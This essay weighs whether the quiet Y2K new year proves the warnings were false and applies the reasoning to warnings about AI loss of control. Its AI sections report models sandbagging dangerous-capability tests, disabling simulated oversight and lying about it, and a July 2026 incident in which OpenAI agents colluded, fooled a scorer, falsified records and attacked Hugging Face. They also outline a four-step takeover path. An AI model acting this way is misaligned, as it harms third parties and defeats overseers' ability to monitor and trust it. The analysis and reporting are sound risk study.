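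But the unrepaired systems may not have been a fair comparison. An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, argues that software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had not prepared. If so, few failures among the unprepared would be less surprising, even if the danger had been real. If the probability of so few failures despite a real danger is 0.7 rather than 0.2, the chance that the danger was real falls only to about 41 per cent.

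People who start with different opinions will still differ from each other at the end. Each result in the table starts from the probability in the first column and uses only one observation.

| Chance that the danger was real, before the event | Repaired systems stay quiet | Unrepaired systems stay quiet without outside help | Unrepaired systems stay quiet, with patches from others |
|---|---|---|---|
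| 10% | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 48% | 17% | 41% |
| 90% | 89% | 65% | 86% |

Someone who was 90 per cent sure the millennium bug was dangerous and someone who was 10 per cent sure can both reason correctly from the quiet new year and still disagree almost as much as before. They would move closer together if the unrepaired systems had no outside help, but would still be far apart.

The argument about Y2K is therefore mostly over whether the right number is nearer to 0.2 or 0.7. The Conversation says there is ample evidence that the bug would have done much more damage without the repairs, and mentions code reviews and preparedness exercises. It gives no figures for how many unprepared organisations received patches or how many failures the patches prevented.

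The likelihood ratio also depends on which danger you mean. Quiet weeks in countries that had done little to prepare would be very surprising if the bug could have caused a worldwide collapse, so they count strongly against that danger. For the claim that large banks would have lost track of their accounts without repairs, the ratio is close to 1, because no major bank had left its systems unrepaired.

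### Elephant repellent and the ozone layer

The prevention paradox makes bad warnings, as well as good ones, hard to refute. Pinker's elephant-repellent salesman can always point to the absence of elephants. But the likelihood ratio is again close to 1, because the customer would see no elephants whether the powder worked or there had never been any elephants to repel.

People who claim to have prevented a disaster should get no credit just because it did not happen, since a preacher could equally claim that prayer had postponed the end of the world. They need other evidence that the disaster was coming and that their actions would have stopped it.

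Such evidence sometimes exists, and Pinker accepts it for the ozone layer. In the essay where he mocks the Y2K repairers, he lists the ozone hole among the global challenges the world has dealt with. He therefore agrees that people can avert a disaster, and that a warning is not false just because the disaster did not happen.

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and they traced the loss to chlorine from CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out. Since then the amount of these gases in the air has fallen, and the ozone layer has slowly begun to recover.

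The ozone case differs from the elephant repellent because people measured both the hazard and the remedy, independently of anyone selling the remedy. The repellent's seller has not checked whether there are elephants or whether the powder works on them. Ozone was already measurably disappearing before the treaty, and afterwards scientists could check whether the treaty was reducing the gases that did the damage.

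Nobody has seen what would have happened to the ozone layer without the treaty. The forecasts of much greater losses come from models of atmospheric chemistry. But scientists can test those models against the losses that did occur, which gives them good reason to believe the forecasts.

The evidence about Y2K is as good as this for many individual systems. An engineer could set the clock forward, watch an unrepaired program fail, repair it, and run the same test again to see whether the repair worked. Some testers, like the Swedish nuclear utility, also had no reason to exaggerate the faults they found. But these tests could not show whether failures would have spread between organisations, so they don't support the claim that the repairs prevented a collapse of society.

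### Do people undervalue prevention?

If people cannot see what prevention achieves, they may give politicians too little credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using data on votes, disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences.

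They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before the election. They allowed for permanent differences between counties, national trends, the amount of damage and the party's previous result in the county. Relief spending won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two was too large to be due to chance.

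This would be reasonable if preparedness did not work, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated its value. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in spending was associated with about 0.1 per cent less damage. Nationally, 1 per cent of the spending was $6.7 million and the damage avoided was $49.4 million, so each dollar spent saved about $7.37 before the next election. Assuming that the benefits wear off gradually, they estimated the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

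These figures are uncertain. Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies that each dollar spent on preparedness saves between about $1.60 and $13 within one election cycle. They also warn that the next dollar might save less than the average one, because governments probably pay for the most urgent projects first. But even the low end exceeds the cost. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and only $195 million on preparedness.

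Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters ignore preparedness, including that voters cannot observe how much damage a disaster would have done without it. They did not test this explanation, which is the prevention paradox, but they did test some of the others. Voters treated projects completed within one presidential term no differently from longer ones, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the reason. Voters did not reward especially large projects either. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, so part of the explanation may be that people like receiving money.

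Survey evidence, however, suggests that voters favour prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 American adults in 2021 whether the government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief. Of these, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. They also asked how likely people would be to vote for an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Extra spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.

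People can support prevention in a survey without consequence, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums dealing only with preparation for natural disasters that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all state referendums that legislatures put on those ballots in a similar period. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, but voters clearly do not reject it on principle.

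The two studies can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, which made prevention as visible as relief. In a real election, voters see hurricane relief on the news but may never hear about a new flood wall. Information also mattered in a study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). The study, published in the journal *Political Behavior*, found that people opposed preparedness because they misunderstood its advantages, rather than because they lacked personal experience of disasters.

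Most people seem to value prevention when they know about it, but they often do not notice when it has worked. People might well have come to believe that Y2K was a hoax even if the repairs had been essential, so the popularity of that belief is only weak evidence that it is true, though this does not show that it is wrong.

People do not always spend too little on prevention. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, where governments invested heavily and perhaps focused too much on the danger. Everyone knew about the threat and could see the precautions. Y2K was more like airport security than flood defences, since it had a famous date and frightening news stories, and organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars before anything had happened. We therefore cannot assume that organisations spent too little on Y2K, or the right amount, just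 because people often neglect prevention.

### What would one false alarm show about the next warning?

According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and anti-vaccine campaigners often cite Y2K as evidence that experts should not be trusted. Anyone who uses Y2K this way against warnings about AI makes two inferences. They infer from the quiet new year that Y2K was a false alarm, and then infer from this that another warning, about a different technology, is probably false too.

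A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows roughly how much one case should matter. If *s* out of *n* past warnings were true, the chance that the next one is true is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary true warning and one imaginary false one to the record, so a short record never makes you completely certain.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 out of 10 past warnings was true. The rule then puts the chance that the next one is true at 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 per cent. Adding Y2K as another false alarm makes the record 1 out of 11 and lowers the estimate by less than two percentage points, to 2 ÷ 13, or about 15 per cent.

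If you count Y2K as a true warning instead, the record becomes 2 out of 11 and the estimate rises to 3 ÷ 13, or about 23 per cent. Whether the repairs were necessary therefore changes the estimate by about eight percentage points in this example. With a longer record, the difference would be smaller.

Evidence about AI itself could easily matter more than the Y2K case. Suppose an observation about AI systems is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Someone who began at 17 per cent should then move to 50 per cent, and someone who began at 15 per cent should move to 48 per cent. Whether they had counted Y2K as a false alarm would then make little difference.

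### Which past warnings should count?

The starting figure of 1 in 10 matters much more than Y2K does, and it depends on which past cases you choose, known to statisticians as the reference class. If you choose 100 predictions that the world was about to end, none of which came true, Laplace's rule gives about 1 per cent. If you choose 10 warnings from engineers about specific faults in machines they had examined, 7 of which were right, it gives 67 per cent. Both records are invented, but they show how two people could use the same rule and reach opposite conclusions.

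Y2K could be classed with the warnings of prophets or with those of computer scientists, because both preachers and programmers warned about it. The same is true of AI, which is feared both by people who have only seen films about robots and by some of the researchers who built it. In his essay, Pinker groups prophets and computer scientists together by what they predict, but the reasons for a warning are probably a better guide to whether it is true.

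That argument can also be abused. Someone who is worried about AI can pick the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger, and someone who isn't can pick the preachers. A fair count would need a rule for which warnings to include, chosen before anyone looks at how they turned out.

Even an honest count could mislabel some old warnings as false, because warnings that people acted on successfully tend to look false (the prevention paradox). If two of the nine false alarms in the illustrative record were averted disasters, the record is 3 out of 10, and the estimate rises from 17 to 33 per cent. People also forget most false alarms, which makes the estimate too high. If the record left out 20 of them, it should have been 1 out of 30, and the estimate falls to about 6 per cent. Either mistake would change the estimate more than the choice of label for Y2K would.

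The essay also contains a very different reference class. Pinker notes that at least 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. If humans are a typical mammal, extinction is almost certain eventually, but the chance in any one century is only about 1 in 10,000. Most of those species died out from natural causes and none developed AI, so this class gives some idea of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but very little of the risk from AI.

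### Why has nobody ever seen a true warning of human extinction?

Every past warning that humanity was about to die out has been wrong. This record is weaker evidence against the next warning than it seems, because if an earlier one had been right, no one would be alive to know it.

If 1,000 civilisations on different planets each faced a danger with a 50 per cent chance of destroying them, about 500 would survive. Historians in all 500 could truthfully write that their civilisation had never died out and that everyone who predicted its end had been mistaken. If the chance of destruction were 1 per cent, about 990 would survive, and their historians could write the same thing. The historians therefore cannot tell from this record alone which of the two dangers their civilisation faced.

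Some philosophers object to this reasoning with the story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen because they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that past dangers were small. Philosophers have not settled which view is right. Even if the objection succeeds, our survival is evidence only about the dangers that people have already faced, and for nearly all of history these did not include AI.

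The problem is less serious for disasters that leave survivors. Pinker points out that the world got through the Cold War, including the years when Stalin and Mao had nuclear weapons. Many people would probably have survived a nuclear war and recorded it, so its absence from our history is evidence about how likely it was. AI accidents that kill some people or cause great damage would also appear in the record, so historians can count them and compare them with what people predicted.

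## In what respects does AI risk resemble the millennium bug?

In both cases, people who worked with a technology warned that a fault in it could do great damage once others depended on it. The two cases differ in most other ways. A difference can affect how likely the danger is to be real or how hard a real danger would be to deal with. If nobody knows how to control a very capable AI system, for example, a disaster would be harder to prevent, but it does not follow that one is coming.

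This section compares the millennium bug with the danger that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

| Feature | Millennium bug | Loss of control over AI | Effect on the AI warning |
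|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2000, and earlier for some systems | None | Harder to refute |
| Understanding of the fault | Visible in the program | Researchers often cannot explain a model's outputs | Less credible, because harder to demonstrate; also harder to rule out |
| Known remedy | Several | No agreed method | Only makes a real danger harder to prevent |
| Testing in advance | Set the clock forward | Models can sometimes recognise a test | Good results reassure less; bad results make it more credible |
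| Reversibility | Staff fixed most failures within hours or days | Little or none, by definition | Only makes a real danger worse |
| Resistance to repair | None | Some, in tests | More credible, and harder to prevent |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the system's owner and its customers | Often outsiders | More credible that a real danger would go unrepaired |
| Who profits from alarm | Consultants and suppliers | Possibly AI companies | Less credible when it comes from them |

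### Can anyone point to the fault?

One of the sceptic's best points is that anyone who doubted that the millennium bug existed could check by reading the code and subtracting the dates, whereas nobody can open an AI system and find a line of code that would lead to human extinction.

People could see the date fault in the code but still disagreed about how much harm it would do. When Anderson asked people in the electricity industry, some thought engineers could easily fix the central systems but would never reach all the meters and switchgear in remote substations. Others thought the opposite.

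Researchers have demonstrated a comparable fault in AI systems, though not in a line of code. Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until its outputs score well, and the score may not capture what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

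These experiments show that training can produce a system that pursues something its developers did not intend. Like a program that gets someone's age wrong, they show that a fault exists, but not that it would do serious harm. The software flaws that Mogull compared to Y2K resemble the date fault much more closely, since a programmer can locate and correct them.

The difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour also makes it harder to show that AI is safe. Kraft could check its controllers and establish that most had no date fault. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, measurable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. This difference should make both those who warn of catastrophe and those who claim AI is safe less confident.

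Engineers could repair the bug by expanding years to four digits, by windowing (inferring the century from the two-digit year) or by replacing the software. Alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, has no comparable fixes. Researchers are working on partial measures, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and using one AI system to oversee another, but Bengio and colleagues still call alignment an open scientific problem.

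If the Y2K repairs averted a disaster, they did so with methods that engineers already understood. Their success gives little reason to expect similar success with AI risk, a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. The lack of a remedy does not make the danger from AI more likely to exist.

### Can anyone test for it in advance?

A program could not detect that testers had set its clock forward, so if it had the bug, it failed in the test just as it would have in January 2000. Some of Anderson's contacts thought that the systems for distributing power across the grid were too large and complex to test at all, but when a program could be tested, passing was usually good evidence that it would work in 2000.

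Passing a test is less reassuring for AI than it was for the millennium bug. Leading models now regularly identify test questions as tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Penalising such behaviour during training reduces it, but can produce models that evade monitoring.

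How much a passed test should reassure us depends on how often a faulty or dangerous system would also pass. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a sound program passes a clock test 99 times in 100 and a faulty one passes once in 100. If you thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a program was faulty, a pass would lower that chance to 1 per cent. Now suppose a safe AI system also passes its test 99 times in 100, but a dangerous one passes half the time. A pass would lower the chance that the system is dangerous only from 50 to about 34 per cent.

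Bad results are still informative if the test is realistic. In one laboratory study, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. A sceptic can fairly object that the researchers invited this behaviour. That objection is harder to make about what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, because nobody had asked for the behaviour there.

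### What did the July 2026 incident show?

OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, on a set of software hacking problems. Some of them broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises.

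*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The trouble began when agents were given impossible problems by mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. Hundreds of agents then cooperated on ways to fool the scorer, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Investigators examined roughly 1,300 records and found falsified actions in about 7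 per cent of them, though the falsifications they found were small and obvious trials.

This counts against Pinker's argument that testing, and a brilliant AI's own understanding of its goal, would prevent an accidental disaster. The harm occurred during a test, and the agents understood what OpenAI wanted. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined it anyway.

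The incident fits better with Pinker's other argument, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The agents were trying to get a passing score, not power. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But many people who worry about AI do not think it needs a desire to dominate to be dangerous. They expect a system with an ordinary goal to hide its actions and gain access to other systems when that helps it reach the goal, and the agents did both. The incident makes this part of the warning more credible.

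AI risk differs most clearly from the millennium bug in that AI systems might falsify the records people use to check them, which date faults did not do. That would make repairs harder and a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

However, people regained control. The attack subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied. According to OpenAI, though, agents continued to compromise its systems after that period.

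OpenAI's precautions also seem to have been poor. A reader commenting on the incident asked why the company had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, which supports the view that ordinary engineering can deal with the danger. But a leading AI company did not isolate its agents well enough even while testing their ability to break into software, so we cannot assume that companies will always take ordinary precautions.

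The investigation was more independent than most official reviews of Y2K, which were usually written by people who had run or overseen the repairs. The investigators took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. Because there was too much material to read, they also relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agreement left out three questions that are important here: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

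### How far is it from there to extinction?

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Their review concluded that current systems did not meet the first condition. The systems failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. But the length of the tasks that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

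The July incident happened after the review's evidence cutoff and makes part of its assessment look out of date. The agents worked together against a real company for days. But this was still far from permanently escaping human control, so the incident does not overturn the review's conclusion about the most severe scenarios. Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree about those scenarios. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

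One of the investigators drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. She sets out how the rest might happen:

1. Agents gain a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company.
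2. They draw in newer and more capable models, and weaken the systems meant to detect them.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control the development of future AI.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, which lets the agents seize power by force.

Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. She also pointed out that the agents in July were not trying to hide from human investigators, and thought future ones might hide successfully.

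Her "50%" is an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Her argument also depends on all four steps succeeding, and a claim about extinction adds a fifth, since a takeover need not kill everyone. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. People who agree about what happened in July can therefore reach very different conclusions about extinction. But this calculation covers only one route, and the total would be higher if there were others.

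Critics mostly attack the later steps. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, who doubts that AI could wipe people out with an engineered virus. He says a design is not enough, because making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of the work right, and an attempt would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more intelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. His reply shows that this route is conceivable but gives no reason to think it likely.

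In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects more generally that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Some parts of the AI warning meet this standard. Researchers can check whether models falsify records or cooperate without permission, and it will become clear in time whether Cotra was right about the first step. Nobody can test the final step in the same way, so belief in it has to rest on theory and judgement.

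It is also unclear whose judgement to trust. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that people in the industry have no framework for assigning such probabilities, and that most know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. An engineer who found a date fault in a bank's software often knew how the bank worked, but an AI researcher may understand models very well without knowing much about viruses or armies. AI researchers' expertise therefore supports the early steps more than the last ones.

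If the last steps towards an AI catastrophe happened, nobody could undo them, whereas staff could reverse most date failures. Fix on failure, which worked for many date faults, assumes that somebody can still repair the system afterwards. But Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as something people can hardly reverse, so irreversibility is part of their definition rather than a finding about AI. Irreversibility makes the possible loss greater but not more likely.

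### Have people been crying wolf about AI?

Some predictions about the millennium bug could be proved wrong before 2000. In 1986 Anderson's manager at the bank predicted that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the new century, and 90-day deposits after that. Some pundits expected widespread failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999. That December, Anderson noted that both dates had passed "without even a ripple", which he found somewhat reassuring.

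A warning about AI that gives no date can't be refuted by a date passing uneventfully, so it shouldn't gain any credit for not having been refuted. Sceptics often go further and say that people have already raised false alarms about AI, since companies keep releasing new systems and no catastrophe has followed.

One writer who worries that AI could cause human extinction looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed and asked for examples on Twitter, but nobody supplied one that met the writer's standard. The search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers mostly shared the same worries. The writer did find some exaggeration. For example, a report on AI governance had proposed strict rules for models no larger than some that companies had already trained and released without disaster. People can easily mistake such a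 proposal for a prediction of disaster.

The same writer rejects the comparison with Y2K for two reasons. The first is that the repairs prevented a disaster, but the evidence leaves partly open whether they did. The second, better reason is that governments were fairly confident before January 2000 because they knew how to fix the bug, and there is no such agreement about AI.

The writer also thinks that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that those who warned of it cried wolf. This deadline would test only whether such AI arrives. If it arrived and did no harm, people would have to ask, as they did after Y2K, whether it had been safe all along or whether precautions had worked.

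James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, places fears about AI in a longer series of panics. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he lists predictions of mass famine, overpopulation and exhausted oil supplies, and regards nuclear weapons as the only technology ever built that could threaten humanity's existence. He also cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But a pandemic did begin almost at once, so the pundit was right about the danger despite overestimating its scale. If Lewis's other cases are like this, his list makes past warnings look less reliable than they were.

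Fears about older technologies often concerned harms far short of extinction. In the 19th century, for example, some doctors wrongly thought the jolting of trains could drive passengers insane. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer comparison. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists from all the relevant fields agreed that the collider was safe, but AI researchers have not reached such an agreement about AI, so the warning about AI deserves to be taken more seriously.

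### Who loses, and who profits from the alarm?

The owner of a system with a date fault usually stood to lose money if it failed, which is why Huber trusted companies to make repairs in time.

AI companies have weaker incentives to prevent harm than companies had to fix the millennium bug. Bengio and colleagues point out that many possible harms fall on third parties, that it is unclear who would be liable, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Hugging Face was one such third party, since it had no part in setting up the test that led to the attack on it. An AI company would also lose everything in a catastrophe, but its loss would be a tiny part of the total. These incentives make companies less likely to remove a real danger without outside pressure, though they don't show that AI is dangerous.

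People who warned about Y2K often gained from doing so. Anderson thought that either the unprepared countries were heading for severe disruption or British consultants were "getting away with one of the biggest scams of all time". AI companies may also gain from fear of their technology. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Lewis similarly thinks companies and commentators use predictions of apocalypse to get attention.

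Y2K consultants sold repairs, while AI companies sell the product they say may be dangerous. A company's warnings may impress investors, but they may also frighten customers and encourage regulation. We therefore can't tell from the incentives alone whether a company is exaggerating the danger or playing it down.

Many of those who warn also have no AI product to sell, and some have quit their jobs to speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that its work was too dangerous. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to the end of the world has made the real harms of AI worse. But he accepts that Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to how people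 there think. Talking Points Memo also considers it too easy to dismiss such warnings as industry scaremongering.

Anderson's manager at the bank also resigned, in February 1987, after his superiors reacted furiously to his warning. His resignation showed that he was sincere, but his warning was correct because the software used two-digit dates. Coxon's resignation is likewise better evidence of his sincerity than of the chance of extinction.

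Journalists also have an incentive to favour alarming stories. Anderson's warnings about the bug got massive coverage in 1997 and 1998, but by the end of 1999, when he had examined the systems and could offer reassurance, reporters found him boring. If reporters treat AI researchers the same way, the public will hear mostly from the alarmed ones, and the headlines will be a poor guide to how many researchers are alarmed.

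## How much precaution is justified when a warning may be a false alarm?

Arguments about Y2K are mostly about whether the danger was real. Whether the spending was reasonable is a separate question, because it depends on what people knew in the 1990s, when they had to decide. A family that insures its house for thirty years and never has a fire has not wasted its money. Similarly, the repairs could have been a sensible bet in 1997 even if Pinker is right that the bug was nearly harmless. They could also have cost several times as much as necessary, even if they averted a disaster.

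A programmer who commented on Quiggin's anniversary essay thought the media would have criticised any policy. If you prepare and nothing happens, they call it a waste of money, and if something does, they report whatever you missed. If you don't prepare, they say you should have foreseen the disaster, or that you were stupid but lucky if nothing happens. Quiggin agreed, though he disagreed with several of the other programmers who commented.

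### Judging a decision by its result

Psychologists call this habit outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation on a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had known the same things beforehand in both cases.

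Across all seven pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 692 people, also found the bias.

Many people concluded that the Y2K repairs were unwise, even though Y2K ended well and outcome bias might have been expected to make them look wise. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, about gambling, helps explain why. Participants thought less of a choice when the option the gambler had turned down would have done well. Large organisations turned down the option of doing nothing about Y2K. Anyone who believes that doing nothing would have turned out fine is likely to think the repairs were foolish, even if nobody could have known that in 1997.

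Ignoring outcomes completely would also be a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, and can teach people about the odds in similar decisions later. The discovery that lifts do not depend on the date is useful to anyone preparing for another date fault, but it is no reason to criticise the engineers who tested lifts to find out.

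### A rule for deciding beforehand

A simple rule is to take a precaution if

probability of the danger × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the precaution.

Engineers who design earthquake alerts face the same problem. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* explains that responding to an alert has a cost whether or not the alert is correct, so a system is worthwhile only if responding costs less than the potential losses. Lowering the alert threshold produces more needless alarms, which add to the cost.

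Suppose the world spent $300 billion on Y2K repairs that, if the danger was real, prevented all of a $3 trillion loss. The repairs were worth making if the chance of disaster was more than 300 ÷ 3,000, or 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what the loss would have been.

The probability in the rule is the chance of disaster if nobody acts. Many forecasts from the late 1990s do not give that probability, because they predicted what would happen despite the repairs. When Anderson gave a 5 per cent chance of serious disruption in Britain, for example, large British companies were already spending heavily on repairs.

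The answer changes if people could have prevented most of the loss more cheaply. Suppose repairing only the most important systems, such as those of banks and government payment offices, would have cost $60 billion and prevented 90 per cent of the loss.

| Choice | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented if the danger was real | Worth it if the chance of disaster was above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair everything instead of nothing | $300 billion | $3,000 billion | 10% |
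| Repair the most important systems instead of nothing | $60 billion | $2,700 billion | about 2% |
| Repair everything instead of only the most important systems | $240 billion | $300 billion | 80% |

Someone who put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent should have preferred selective repair to repairing everything, and repairing everything to doing nothing. Quiggin took a similar position and wanted only critical systems repaired in advance.

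Selective repair was difficult because people first had to find out which systems were both important and faulty. A commenter who had worked on the bug told Quiggin that a team could check 100 systems and find nothing, then find a fault in the next one that was either trivial or far-reaching. The cost of selective repair therefore includes the cost of checking. But by late 1999, tests had shown that very few embedded chips would fail, which made checking microwave ovens harder to justify than it had been in 1997.

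One small company seems to have got the balance about right. Its IT manager, commenting on a 2006 post by John Q, recalled that the firm had bought a couple of books, spent a day checking its critical systems and stocked up on supplies. He had put the chance of serious trouble with a major supplier at about 2 per cent, and of a power cut lasting more than a day or two at about 0.1 per cent. Those odds justified the price of extra stock but not of a generator. He also reasoned that a long power cut would shut down most of his customers too, so a generator would have prevented little of the loss. He wrote this after the event, so hindsight may have improved his estimates.

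### Where the rule strains for AI

The rule is harder to apply to AI because people disagree so much about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI model would save a million lives a year through better medicine. Delaying it by six weeks would lead to about 115,000 deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 70,000.

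Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction should accept the delay if it removes even one part in 7,000 of the danger, but someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 should reject it even if it removes all of the danger. No experiment can settle which of them is right. It is also unclear how much of the danger a delay would remove. Y2K engineers could test whether a repaired program worked, but nobody has a comparable test for whether six more weeks of safety work make extinction less likely.

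A different problem arises when some people also count in the loss everyone who would have lived in the future if humanity had survived. If that makes the loss a thousand times larger, the delay only has to lower the risk by about 1 in 70 million to be justified, and even the sceptic in the example might accept the delay. With enough future people, the rule would support any precaution, however expensive, against any danger that was not impossible.

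If a tiny chance of an enormous loss could justify pausing AI, it could also justify rushing ahead, because advanced AI might have a tiny chance of saving humanity from an asteroid or a pandemic. Choosing between pausing and hurrying therefore also requires judging which danger is more likely and which action would do more to reduce it.

A precaution can also mean giving up benefits, and it may let a less careful rival get ahead. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow AI development but not stop it altogether, because he thinks AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. These positions are consistent if a short delay mostly postpones the benefits, while a permanent halt would lose them.

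### Pinker's case against taking tiny risks seriously

Pinker would object to putting a probability into the rule, since he thinks probabilities for very rare events are only measures of someone's confidence. He does not think past statistics solve this problem. Researchers can plot the sizes of past wars or cyberattacks and extend the curve to much larger ones, but the few extreme cases are too scattered to fit the curve reliably.

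Pinker is right that such figures are unreliable, and anyone who gives the chance of extinction to a decimal place is claiming too much. But people who decline to give a number still have to decide what to do. If they take no precautions, they are acting as though the danger is too unlikely to justify them. Pinker makes a similar judgement when he puts AI in the same class as Y2K. A more modest method is to work out how likely the danger must be for a precaution to be justified, and then ask whether the true probability could plausibly be higher.

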